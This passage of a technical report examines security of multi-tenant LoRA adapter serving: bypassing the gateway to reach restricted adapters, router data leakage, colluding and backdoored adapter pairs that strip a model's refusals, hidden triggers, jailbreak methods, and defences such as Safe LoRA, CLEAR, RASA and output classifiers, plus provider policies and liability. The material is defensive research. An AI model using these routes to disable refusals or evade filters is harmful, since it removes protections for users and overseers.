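In IBM's design, the gateway enforces the rule. The tutorial describes no second check at the vLLM server, which runs any loaded adapter that a request names. If Charlie could connect to that server directly, he could probably list the adapters and request the z17 one by name. An API key wouldn't stop him if his requests and Alice's used the same key. If the server also exposed its loading endpoints, Charlie might be able to replace an adapter.

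Venkatesh and colleagues write in the companion post that unauthorised users can't access restricted adapters "under any circumstances". This is true only if every request must pass through the gateway. Kubernetes, the cluster software that llm-d runs on, normally lets programs in the same cluster connect to one another unless the operator restricts them. A compromised program elsewhere in the cluster could therefore bypass the gateway and connect directly to the model server, even if that server has no public address.

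The server's metrics could also reveal which adapters are in use. To confirm which adapter ran, the tutorial reads a vLLM metric from inside the server's container, without a token. The metric lists adapters by name, with the time of the latest request for each. Anyone else who could read it would learn when each adapter was last used, without inferring it from loading delays.

A provider should use network rules to allow only the gateway and the routing component to connect to the model server, and only monitoring software to read its metrics. For sensitive adapters, the gateway could also sign a short-lived message naming the caller and the permitted adapter, and the server could refuse any request without one. The provider could run the most sensitive adapters on a separate server, so that one mistake in the network rules doesn't expose every adapter. It also needs to keep the caches of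 different permission groups apart, for example by using a different salt for each group.

### Can the router leak protected data?

Training a router on data from several protected domains can leave information about that data in the router's weights, because the router learns which hidden states are typical of each adapter's subject. Someone who obtains the router could test different texts to see which ones it assigns to a restricted adapter with unusual confidence. This might reveal the adapter's subject, or even whether its training data included a particular document.

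For this reason, Fleshman and Van Durme avoid training a router in SEQR. They base their concern on earlier research into extracting information from models and don't test an attack on a router. SEQR's shared A matrix holds random numbers, so it contains no information about anyone's data. The mean and standard deviation used for calibration come from each adapter's training data, but these two numbers reveal much less than a trained network could.

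Although SEQR avoids training, someone who could see its routing scores might guess what a restricted adapter had learned, because SEQR relies on adapters responding more strongly to text like their training data. The server should therefore calculate scores only for permitted adapters and never return the scores to the client.

AdapterSwap's router is more exposed because it is fitted to samples from every protected partition. Even when the server excludes restricted adapters, the data used to train them affects how the router represents each question. *AC-LoRA* describes a system that selects adapters by permission and similarity to the question, without training a router. It stores embeddings of the documents used to train each adapter, and these embeddings need the same protection as the documents themselves.

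LoRAWeaver's prototypes carry a similar risk because each one summarises just 20 training examples. D Souza and colleagues warn that someone with the prototypes might infer the subject of the examples, test whether a candidate text matches them, or partly reconstruct them. They don't measure how well these attacks work.

They suggest several safeguards for sensitive data:

- require a minimum number of examples for each prototype
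- limit how much any one example can affect the average
- add random noise, if necessary with a formal privacy guarantee (differential privacy).

All of these could make routing less accurate, but the paper doesn't measure by how much. A provider that doesn't need to publish its prototypes can avoid much of the risk by giving each prototype the same access restrictions as the adapter it represents.

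### Permitted adapters can still be harmful

Access rules control who can use an adapter but not how it behaves, so a backdoor works just as well for an authorised user as for anyone else. A tenant that owns both adapters in a colluding pair, like the ones Ding built, would pass every permission check. Shaaban and Elmahallawy exclude misuse by authorised key holders from their security claims because their system can't distinguish it from legitimate use.

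Narrow permissions make testing easier. A library of 100 adapters has 4,950 possible pairs, but a user who may use only ten adapters can reach 45. If many users have the same permissions, the provider can test those pairs once for the whole group. It still has to decide what to do about pairs that fail and about combinations of three or more.

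## What can be enforced when adapters are combined?

A provider can enforce which adapters run together, how strongly each one runs, and what the server does when a request calls for an untested combination. These rules work on malicious adapters as well as benign ones, because they don't depend on detecting anything in the weights. Other methods correct an adapter's weights, add a safety adapter, or check the text with a separate model. These often reduce harmful answers a lot, but their results vary between models and tests.

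### Why a short list makes testing affordable

A library of n adapters contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the library:

| Adapters | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 166,616,670,000 |

The cost of testing one pair depends on the test. A rough estimate for a model with 8 billion weights might assume:

- 400 harmful requests, with answers of up to 512 tokens
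- 250 harmless requests, with answers of up to 150 tokens
- a GPU that generates 2,000 tokens per second in large batches and costs $2 an hour
- one extra minute to load the adapters and classify the answers.

The two token limits come from the experiments in *CLEAR* (2026), which introduces a safety adapter discussed below. The other figures are assumed round numbers. With these figures, the answers contain at most 242,300 tokens and take about two minutes to generate, so the whole test takes three minutes and costs 10 cents.

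| Combinations tested | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from 50 adapters | 61 hours | $123 |
| All sets of three from 50 adapters | 980 hours | $1,960 |
| All pairs from 10,000 adapters | 2.5 million hours | $5 million |
| All sets of three from 10,000 adapters | 8.3 billion hours | $16.7 billion |

*Colluding LoRA* describes exhaustive testing of a 10,000-adapter repository as computationally intractable. This is true if the tests must cover combinations of every size, but a large company could afford to test every pair once. Keeping the results current is harder. Each new adapter adds 10,000 pairs, or about $1,000 of testing, and a new base model or a change of precision requires retesting every pair. With an approved list of 50 adapters, a new one adds 50 pairs, or about $5 of testing.

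A provider could also screen many pairs with a much smaller test of 20 harmful requests. If a pair makes the model comply with half of all harmful requests, the chance that the model refuses all 20 is about one in a million. Generating 20 answers takes about five seconds. This test would miss the milder losses from ordinary interference, such as a rise in harmful answers from 8% to 16%, but a test with 400 requests would show such a rise fairly clearly.

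Neither test would find a combination that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a trigger. *Colluding LoRA* cites earlier attacks on merged models that work this way.

### Six rules and their limits

| Rule | Where the provider applies it | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter per request by default | Serving engine | An adapter that is harmful alone |
| A list of tested combinations | Gateway or router | Harm that the tests missed |
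| Limits on adapter strength | Serving engine | Harm that needs only a small correction |
| A test before a combination's first use | Separate test server | Hidden triggers |
| Falling back to the base model | Gateway or router | Harmful answers from the base model itself |
| A record of the adapters behind each response | Serving engine, after routing | The first harmful answers |

The first rule requires little change where the engine already accepts only one adapter per prompt, as vLLM does. A tenant could get around it by uploading the sum of two adapters as a single file. But the provider would then test the same model that will answer requests, so a colluding pair of adapters would lose its main advantage.

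The list provides exceptions for customers who need several skills at once. Each entry should specify the exact files, their strengths, the base model and its precision. It should also cover the whole set, so if adapters A, B and C pass in pairs, the provider still needs to test all three together. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* makes the same point about interference, so its method makes a separate prediction for the full set.

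That method could help a provider decide what to test first. It compares adapters early in training and estimates how much of each adapter's skill will remain after a merge. The paper associates a cosine above 0.7 between two corrections with excessive amplification, and one below −0.2 with cancellation. If the estimate is too uncertain, the method keeps the adapters separate. The published results come from a simulator and pilot runs, so these thresholds are only starting points. The method is designed to detect accidental conflicts, and an attacker could presumably build a pair that looks compatible.

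Adapter authors can discourage unapproved combinations too. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) describes adapters designed to work normally alone but perform badly after a merge. The experiments merged one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones and measured accuracy on each task. The method may protect an author's work from reuse, but a provider can't rely on it for safety. A malicious author wouldn't add the protection, and a model that performs badly may still comply with harmful requests.

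### How should a provider limit adapter strength?

The provider should limit the size of s·BA, where BA is an adapter's correction and s is the strength by which the server multiplies it. Lowering s can reduce ordinary interference, since halving all the strengths recovered most of the lost accuracy in the four-adapter merge by Aharon and colleagues. But a limit on s alone is not enough, because an adapter's author can cancel a halving of s by doubling B.

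A size limit affects some legitimate adapters much more than others. In the same merge, the mathematics adapter had a total size of 16.6 and the general language adapter 1.1. A maximum of 4 would cut the mathematics adapter to about a quarter of its strength and leave the language adapter unchanged. The limit also wouldn't exclude backdoors, since the ones Lelle built barely changed the size of an adapter's corrections.

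The provider also needs to set a minimum strength of zero. Negative strengths can have legitimate uses, as with the mathematics adapter in that merge, but if a caller could set one for a safety adapter, the server would subtract the correction that produces refusals.

It is still unclear whether a colluding pair of adapters works at much lower strengths, so the provider should treat each set of strengths as a separate combination or test several points within the range it allows.

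### What happens when a request needs an untested combination?

A three-minute test is too slow to run while a user waits. The server can answer the first request with one approved adapter or the base model, and send the combination to a separate machine for testing. If the combination passes, later requests can use it.

This suits services where customers keep using the same combinations. In the Alibaba image service described earlier, 68 recurring pairs accounted for most requests that used several adapters. Testing all of them would take 3.4 hours if each took three minutes, although image tests would need different prompts and classifiers. The provider should limit how many new combinations a tenant can submit, or one tenant could fill the test queue.

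Falling back to the base model is safe only if the base model refuses harmful requests by itself. If the refusals come from a safety adapter, the fallback should be the base model plus that adapter. If the server changes adapters mid-conversation, it also has to reprocess earlier messages, because the stored keys and values were computed with the old combination. The server should tell the application when it falls back, since an answer without the specialist adapter may be wrong in ways a user wouldn't notice.

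### What to record with every response

If a provider discovers a harmful combination a month after approving it, it needs to find the responses that used it. A useful record includes:

- the base model's version and precision
- the hash and strength of every adapter that ran
- the versions of the router and the approved list
- any fallback, and the results of any safety classifiers.

The engine should write this record after routing, because the adapter named in the request may not be the one that ran. Complete records become large when the router chooses adapters for every token. If a model has 64 adapted matrices and uses two adapters at each, a 500-token answer involves 64,000 adapter choices. The provider could store the total weight given to each adapter and keep full details for only a sample of requests.

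It could also store the prompt and rerun the request later, but it would then have to keep private text, and small numerical differences in the rerun might change a close routing decision. Even the short record can reveal which customers were active and what they were working on, so it needs the same access restrictions as the adapters.

### Safe LoRA: correcting the weights

A provider can also change the adapters themselves. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use two versions of the same model, one from before it learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and one from after. For each matrix, the method has four steps:

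1. Subtract the earlier weights from the later ones to get V, the change made by this training.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. Multiply the adapter's correction BA by C, and find the cosine between the result and the original correction.
4. If the cosine is below a chosen threshold, replace BA with C·BA.

C gives the most weight to output directions that the safety training changed strongly. Hsu and colleagues also describe a standard projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but if V is square and invertible, this formula gives the identity matrix, which would leave every adapter unchanged. Their main results use the version in step 2, which is also about 250 times as fast to compute.

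Safe LoRA worked well in the original tests but less consistently in later ones by Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*. The table gives attack success rates. The first three rows come from the original paper and the last two from the later one:

| Model | Adapter's training examples | No adapter | Adapter | Adapter after Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful | 3.0% | 95.8% | 3.0% |
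| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1,000 ordinary, 100 harmful | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful | 7.3% | 94.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19,000 ordinary, 1,000 harmful | 2.7% | 60.6% | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 19,000 ordinary, 1,000 harmful | 2.5% | 48.9% | 4.0% |

The threshold may explain part of the difference. The later study used the software's default, whereas Hsu and colleagues had to correct about 11% of the adapted layers in Llama-2 and 35% in Llama-3 to get a good balance between safety and usefulness. A provider would therefore have to tune the method for each base model. Both studies used a crude measure of harm, counting an answer as harmful if it contained no familiar refusal phrase.

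CSULoRA avoids the threshold. It keeps only the strongest directions in V and splits each adapter's correction into four parts, according to whether the input and output directions match V's. It leaves the part that matches on both sides unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

1 / (1 + λ)

λ is the ratio of that part's squared size to a reference value, which is based mainly on the part that matches on both sides. The method halves the part when λ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when λ is 3.

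This reduced attack success to 1.7% on Llama-3.2 and 1.4% on Gemma. The Llama adapter's average instruction-following score fell from 83.0% to 79.2%, while Gemma's rose slightly. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues treat the directions in V as only a proxy for safety, and they didn't test attackers who adapt to the method. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers may find ways around Safe LoRA because its workings are public.

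### Does Safe LoRA detect harmful pairs?

Safe LoRA's scores didn't clearly distinguish the two adapters in *Colluding LoRA* from a harmless one. One likely reason is that V reflects training in instruction following as well as refusal, so a well-made adapter can score well whatever its effect on safety.

The test scored the adapters separately. A provider that uses this method should also score their sum, because two corrections can each match the safety direction and cancel when combined. As a simple example, suppose the first number in each row is the part along the safety direction and the second is everything else:

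| Correction | Along the safety direction | Everything else | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adapter | 2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Second adapter | −2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both adapters pass but their sum fails. This follows from the formula for a standard projection, but we don't know whether real colluding pairs cancel in this way. *Colluding LoRA* also didn't test whether Safe LoRA could repair the combined model. For now, Safe LoRA is better suited to reducing accidental damage than to approving combinations.

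### Safety adapters that compete with task adapters

A provider could add one safety adapter to all task adapters instead of correcting each one. The safety adapter and a task adapter may have conflicting effects on the model, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that refusal training with LoRA produced changes largely perpendicular to the base model's weights, which may explain why the training did little harm to general abilities. But a safety adapter that is perpendicular to the base weights is not necessarily perpendicular to a particular task adapter. Even the nearly perpendicular LoRI adapters described earlier lost some refusals after merging.

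Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) tested safety and task training together more directly in *SafeGene*. They extracted a safety adapter for each of five models, then added it to versions fine-tuned for four tasks. On average, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the safety adapter lowered it to 28.4%. Task accuracy stayed at about 90%. The reduction in attack success rate ranged from 4.4 percentage points on Llama-3-8B to 21.5 on the smallest Qwen model.

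The method uses a few examples from each new task to adjust the safety adapter's strength in each layer. On one Qwen model, skipping this step raised the share of harmful responses by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points, so a provider could probably use one fixed safety adapter for many tasks if it retests each combination. But the system still answers more than a quarter of harmful requests in these tests, so it needs other protection too.

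### What if the router leaves out the safety adapter?

A router that chooses between safety and task adapters might not select the safety adapter. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a router that merges up to 20 adapters and gives almost no weight to those that seem unrelated to the request. For a harmful chemistry question, a chemistry adapter might seem far more relevant than one trained on refusals.

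Even when the router selects a safety adapter, the adapter can have little effect. Suppose the router scores two task adapters at 2 each and the safety adapter at 0. A softmax turns these scores into weights of about 47%, 47% and 6%, so the safety adapter contributes only about 6% of its usual correction.

The simplest remedy is to exclude the safety adapter from routing. The router divides its weight among the task adapters, and the server then adds the safety adapter at a strength the provider sets. No prompt or adapter description can then make the router leave it out, but a strong task adapter could still cancel its effect.

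### CLEAR: a safety adapter for risky requests

A safety adapter that always runs can make the model less useful. *CLEAR* instead adjusts its strength to the estimated risk of each request:

h′ = (W + g·ΔW)h

Here h is the input to a layer, W is the base matrix, ΔW is the safety adapter's correction and g is a number between 0 and 1. Before the answer begins, a small network called a gate computes g from the base model's hidden states for the prompt, and the server uses that g for the whole answer. A request with g = 0.1 gets a tenth of the safety correction.

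The researchers trained the gate on about 262,000 safe and unsafe prompts. The training included harmful requests in disguise and harmless ones that resemble them. They trained the adapter itself only on safe responses to the unsafe prompts. The table compares CLEAR with the base model and a safety adapter that is always on:

| Model and method | Attack success (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Maths (GSM8K) |
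|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, always on | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, CLEAR | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% |

CLEAR preserved more mathematical ability than the always-on adapter. On Gemma, however, it doubled the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused, while the always-on adapter slightly reduced that share. XSTest's harmless requests are chosen to sound dangerous, so the model would probably refuse a smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary traffic.

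The main weakness is the gate, because the safety adapter is barely applied if the gate gives a harmful request a low score. The gate was tested on four sizes of Qwen model. Its ability to separate safe from unsafe prompts, measured on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.78 with 0.5 billion weights to 0.96 on the largest model, with 7 billion. The tests covered only single requests, and a conversation that gradually becomes harmful might get a low score at each step.

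Task adapters would create another problem for CLEAR because they change the hidden states that its gate relies on. A malicious adapter could perhaps make harmful prompts look safe to the gate. The provider could prevent this by computing g with the task adapters switched off, but this would require processing each prompt an extra time. It would then also have to test each task adapter with the safety adapter at several values of g. *CLEAR* doesn't report experiments of this kind.

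### RASA: repairing experts instead of avoiding them

Research on mixture-of-experts models suggests that it would be a mistake for a provider to deal with an unsafe adapter by training the router not to choose it. In Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, ordinary safety training made models look safe partly because the router stopped sending harmful requests to unsafe experts, while the experts themselves remained largely unrepaired.

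The researchers tested this by forcing the trained model to use its original routing while it processed each prompt. The table shows the share of harmless answers for OLMoE, an open model, under three existing methods of getting around refusals:

| Type of attack | Ordinary training, new routing | Ordinary training, original routing | RASA, new routing | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
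| FlipAttack | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

RASA first compares which experts run when the model refuses a harmful request with which run when a disguised version succeeds. It treats experts that run more often in the second case as candidates for repair, and trains only those while keeping the router fixed. It then keeps the experts fixed and trains the router to route the disguised request more like the plain one. RASA alternates between these two training stages.

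Further tests support the choice of which experts to repair. When the researchers restored the repaired experts' old weights, the share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92%. An attack designed to steer requests to unrepaired experts succeeded 12% of the time against RASA, compared with 60% after ordinary training.

RASA raised the Qwen model's refusal rate for harmless but sensitive-sounding requests from 5% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the attacks used in training. Training against one attack often gave little protection against others. About half of adaptive attacks carried out over several conversation turns still succeeded, even against an extended version of RASA.

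Providers that use adapter routers should test each adapter with the router switched off. If an adapter gives harmful answers whenever it runs, a low routing score doesn't fix it, because a new prompt, a router update or a direct request by name could activate it again. This recommendation rests on an analogy, since Liang and colleagues didn't study LoRA adapters. But adapters are easier to deal with than built-in experts, because a provider can remove a bad one from the library.

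### Classifiers outside the adapted model

A separate model can check the prompt before routing, the answer after generation, or both. Tenants' adapters can't change this model's weights, so it gives some protection even if an untested combination runs by mistake. Checking the answer is particularly useful against colluding pairs, because the requests in those experiments were openly harmful and the failure was in the response.

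Llama Guard 3 flagged every answer that the combined Qwen model in *Colluding LoRA* gave to the AdvBench requests, so a provider using it as a filter would have blocked them all. The adapters weren't trained to avoid detection, though. A classifier that blocks everything would also get the same score, so Llama Guard 3's false alarms matter just as much.

Error rates vary so much between classifiers and tests that no single figure is a safe guide. Two recent comparisons illustrate the problem:

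- *CLEAR* used PromptGuard, a detector for prompt injection and attempts to get around refusals, to sort the XSTest prompts. It flagged nearly all of them, including the harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between what the detector was built for and the test.
- Wang and colleagues judged answers from the same fine-tuned Qwen models with two classifiers. One, Beaver-dam-7B, counted about 43% as harmful. The other, Qwen3.5-Flash, counted 80 out of 2,400, or 3.3%, on a smaller sample of the same benchmarks.

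The second comparison shows that a provider can't interpret a claim such as "3% harmful answers" without knowing who or what judged them, though it doesn't establish which classifier was right. Before choosing a filter, the provider should have people label a sample of its own traffic and measure both missed harm and false alarms.

Even a fairly accurate classifier produces many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others would block 900 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 20 blocked requests would be harmful.

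Filters also add computation and delay. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion weights, as many as some of the models it would protect, while the CLEAR gate in the same comparison has about 664,000. The server must hold back the text until the check finishes, or the user may see part of a harmful answer before the filter blocks it. A general safety filter would probably also miss a backdoor that promotes a brand or gives a wrong answer to a business question.

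Classifier results are more useful when the provider also records which adapters were active. If answers from adapters A and B together trigger the filter far more often than answers from either one alone, the provider can suspend the combination and repeat the full test. The comparison should use similar requests, because a pair that customers choose for medical or security questions may trigger the filter more often even when it behaves well.

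## What do hosted providers check, and who answers for a harmful combination?

Providers that train a customer's model usually test it for harmful answers before it goes live. Those that accept adapters trained elsewhere publish checks on the file and its compatibility with the base model, but their adapter guides describe no safety test. OpenAI, Microsoft, Together AI, Fireworks AI and Cloudflare describe requests that use one adapted model at a time. If a provider's own router combined two customers' adapters and someone was hurt, existing contracts and laws would only partly determine who was responsible.

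### Services that train the model for the customer

OpenAI's customers upload training examples, and OpenAI produces the tuned model. Customers must start from an OpenAI model or an earlier fine-tuned version of one, so they can't bring an adapter from elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company then tests the new model in 13 categories, including violence, hate and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. The guide doesn't give the pass marks or the number of test prompts, so outsiders can't estimate how much harmful behaviour could get through.

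Customers can also fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned. This adds one set of changes to another, much as composition does, but OpenAI tests the resulting model, so a harmful combination would be tested as a whole.

The same training data can pass OpenAI's safety evals and later fail them with the same settings, according to a customer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. A pass is therefore evidence about only one model under one version of the test.

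OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027. Tuned models keep running until their base models shut down, which is January 14 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains that the company's tuning service uses LoRA. A March 2025 version of the documentation describes two checks. Microsoft first screens the training data and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity level. It then tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. According to the newer guide, safety evaluations for a paused job must finish before the customer can use the partly trained model.

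Only people with an owner's role can deploy a tuned model. For OpenAI models, they can choose automatic deployment, which deploys the model as soon as training succeeds, perhaps before anyone at the company has read its answers. Microsoft filters prompts and answers by default in its Azure OpenAI service, though customers can change the settings.

Tests of the tuned model can miss a hidden trigger, as can the vetting methods described earlier. Screening the training data may not help either, because *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) points out that an attacker's data can look completely innocent.

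### Services that accept adapters from outside

Together AI, which hosts open models, lets customers upload adapters from their own machines, Hugging Face or cloud storage. It automatically checks that the weights are in safetensors format and that the adapter fits its base model. Those checks would catch many of the faulty files that Aharon and colleagues found, but they don't test how the adapter behaves.

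Fireworks AI also accepts adapters trained elsewhere. It can merge one adapter into the base model or load several separately on one deployment, where each request specifies which one to use. The two options can run at different precisions. Fireworks doesn't support separate adapters on deployments that use 8-bit or 4-bit weights, but it can merge an adapter at 16 bits and then reduce the result to 8 bits. A customer who tests an adapter on one kind of deployment and serves it on the other should therefore repeat the safety tests.

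Fireworks also warns of a fault that could remove an adapter without an error. If a customer requests a hardware configuration that Fireworks hasn't validated for that exact base model, the system may ignore the request and use a default. The customer may then get the base model's behaviour with no obvious cause. This would be most serious if the adapter supplied the model's refusals, because the model would lose that protection.

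Cloudflare's Workers AI service, which runs open models, limits each adapter's file type, size and rank, and allows up to 100 adapters per account, according to *Using LoRA adapters* (last updated in August 2026). Customers can't edit an adapter's files after uploading them, so new weights need a new entry. This stops anyone from swapping the weights behind an existing entry, but Cloudflare describes the restriction as temporary and plans to allow edits.

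Fireworks on Foundry, a Microsoft service still in preview, works very differently from Microsoft's own fine-tuning. It lets customers run models on Fireworks' systems. Microsoft says it doesn't evaluate the safety of these models and that customers are "solely responsible" for deciding whether a model is suitable. Microsoft's default filter still applies unless the customer selects another. The service accepts only complete models, but a customer could merge an adapter into a supported model and import the result.

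The table compares these services. "Not stated" means that the guides don't cover the point, and the provider may still do something about it.

| Service | Adapters trained elsewhere? | Published check before use | Filter on live requests | Separation of customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fine-tuning | No | Answers in 13 harm categories | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft fine-tuning | No, customers supply data | Training data and the tuned model's answers | On by default, adjustable | Tuned models reserved for the customer |
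| Fireworks on Foundry | Complete models only | No safety evaluation by Microsoft | On by default, adjustable | Provisioned capacity not shared |
| Together AI | Yes | File format and base-model fit | Not stated | Adapter and endpoint must share an account |
| Fireworks AI | Yes | No safety test stated | Not stated | Dedicated deployments, other options not stated |
| Cloudflare | Yes | File type, size and rank limits | Not stated | Adapters belong to an account, GPU sharing not stated |

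Some of these entries need qualification. Microsoft's promise that tuned models are available exclusively to the customer comes from a copy of its privacy terms on another site. The same-account rule comes from Together AI's *Serve multiple LoRA adapters on one endpoint*, which covers the company's older type of endpoint. Each endpoint of that type can hold five or 16 adapters, depending on the base model, and the adapters share its hardware.

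Fireworks AI keeps a customer's models private by default, but any account can deploy a model once its owner publishes it. Cloudflare probably shares base models between customers, because its *Running fine-tuned models on Workers AI with LoRAs* (2024) describes keeping them loaded on its GPUs for adapter requests. None of these guides explains whether customers share a prefix cache, which would determine whether the timing attacks described earlier could work.

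Uploading two adapters as a single file matters more on services that check only the file, because that check would reveal nothing about the combination. For example, stacking the matrices of two rank-16 adapters makes one rank-32 adapter, which is within Cloudflare's rank limit and has exactly the same effect as adding both.

### Image services where users set the weights

Some image services let users combine adapters. In 2025, for example, the hosting company fal offered an interface for the image model FLUX that accepted a list of LoRA files with a strength for each. The server merged them to make the picture. Callers could switch the interface's safety checker on or off.

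User-set strengths make it much harder to test every combination in advance. A catalogue of 100 adapters has 4,950 pairs, and if users can choose among ten strengths for each adapter, those pairs have 495,000 possible settings. Testing them all would cost $49,500 at the 10 cents per test estimated earlier for language models. Users who can supply their own files could also add a new adapter at any time.

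Checking the finished image is more practical because the same check works whichever adapters ran. It would catch nudity or gore better than it would catch the changes in *LoRango*, which could look harmless to a filter without access to the user's request.

Users who choose their own adapters and strengths bear more responsibility for the result than users whose adapters a router picks. But they may have no way to know that two popular styles interact badly, so a provider that learns of a harmful pair should block it for everyone.

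### What the terms assign to the customer

Together AI's terms of service, updated in May 2026, make the customer responsible for the service's inputs and outputs. The terms define the customer's content as text, images or prompts, which doesn't clearly include an uploaded adapter. The customer is still responsible for the output, and the terms make no exception for harm caused by an adapter someone else trained.

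The terms also cap what either side can recover from the other at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither side can claim lost profits or other indirect losses. A customer who had paid $20,000 and then faced a $500,000 claim over a harmful answer could normally recover at most $20,000 from Together. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Together promises to defend customers against some intellectual property claims, up to $1 million, but not against claims about harmful answers.

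Together's terms prohibit customers from testing the service for vulnerabilities without permission. A customer would therefore need Together's agreement before using the cache tests described earlier to check whether other tenants can affect its requests.

Testing a model's answers is easier. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations in addition to its own, which cover 13 categories. Microsoft offers a tool in which one AI model sends adversarial prompts to the customer's application and another rates the answers for harm. Because the tool tests the whole application, it could test a combination of adapters, as long as the same combination runs during the test and in service.

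### The EU AI Act and modified models

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. These models include most of the large language models that adapters modify. If someone else modifies a model enough to become a provider too, their duties cover only the modification.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a rough threshold for this. A person who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Almost no adapter comes close. A common estimate of training computation is

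operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³. An adapter trained for three passes over 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each needs at most 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which falls short of that third by a factor of about 170,000.

Combining two finished adapters involves no training, so a provider would be very unlikely to take on new duties under this rule just because its router blended them, even if the blend was much more dangerous than either adapter. Computation is a poor measure of risk here, since Lelle's backdoor needed only 25 poisoned examples.

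Other parts of the Act depend on how people use a system. Someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, for instance by turning a general assistant into a tool for screening job applicants, takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system once those duties apply. Even a tenant with a very small adapter could take on these duties. The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, so that the provider gets the information it needs.

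The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, rather than the Act, covers who pays compensation. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer of a defective product and sometimes from the maker of a defective component. The directive covers injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial losses. A company can't use contract terms to escape this liability to the injured person.

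### OWASP's advice on adapters

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, includes LoRA adapters in its 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications* as a supply-chain risk, meaning one that comes from using someone else's component. A malicious adapter can compromise a sound base model. OWASP mentions both shared merging projects and inference engines that download adapters, including vLLM.

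OWASP recommends using models from verifiable sources, checking signatures and file hashes, and testing third-party models against attacks before adopting them. This advice is voluntary and mostly covers individual components. It could still matter in a dispute, because a provider that ignored widely published advice would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

### Two approved adapters and one harmful answer

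Suppose a pharmacy chain uploads an adapter that answers questions about medicines, and a fitness company uploads one that gives brief, confident coaching advice. Both pass the provider's tests. A pharmacy customer asks the chain's app about a painkiller, and the provider's router blends the two adapters. The answer recommends a dangerous dose without the usual warning, and the customer ends up in hospital.

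The provider seems the most responsible of the three companies. It chose the combination and was the only one that could have tested it. The pharmacy may not have known that the second adapter existed, and the fitness company had no connection with the person who was hurt.

The contract could instead leave the pharmacy with most of the cost, even if the provider's router caused the problem, because terms like Together's make the pharmacy responsible for the output. The pharmacy could argue that running an untested blend for medical questions was gross negligence, which would remove the liability cap. *Colluding LoRA*, published in 2026, makes it harder for a provider to argue that a harmful combination of safe adapters was unforeseeable.

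The injured customer never agreed to the provider's terms and could claim against the pharmacy, whose name is on the app, or possibly the provider. A claim against the fitness company would be harder, because a court would have to decide whether an adapter that is safe alone can count as defective. No court appears to have ruled on a case like this, so these are arguments about how existing rules might apply.

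Different facts would shift the responsibility:

| Change to the case | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy requested both adapters | The pharmacy bears more, especially if the provider had warned that the pair was untested |
| The fitness company designed its adapter to cause harm in combination | The fitness company is mainly to blame, but the provider still has to explain why it ran an untested pair |
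| The provider tested the pair and missed the fault | The provider has a better defence if the test was suitable for medical questions |
| The answer would have been just as harmful with the pharmacy's adapter alone | The combination is no longer the cause, and the pharmacy's own training and testing matter most |

Together's same-account rule would prevent the original case because the two companies' adapters could never share an endpoint. Microsoft's promise to reserve tuned models for the customer would also prevent it. A provider that wants to blend adapters from different customers should get each customer's explicit consent and state in the contract who tests the combinations and who pays if one causes harm.

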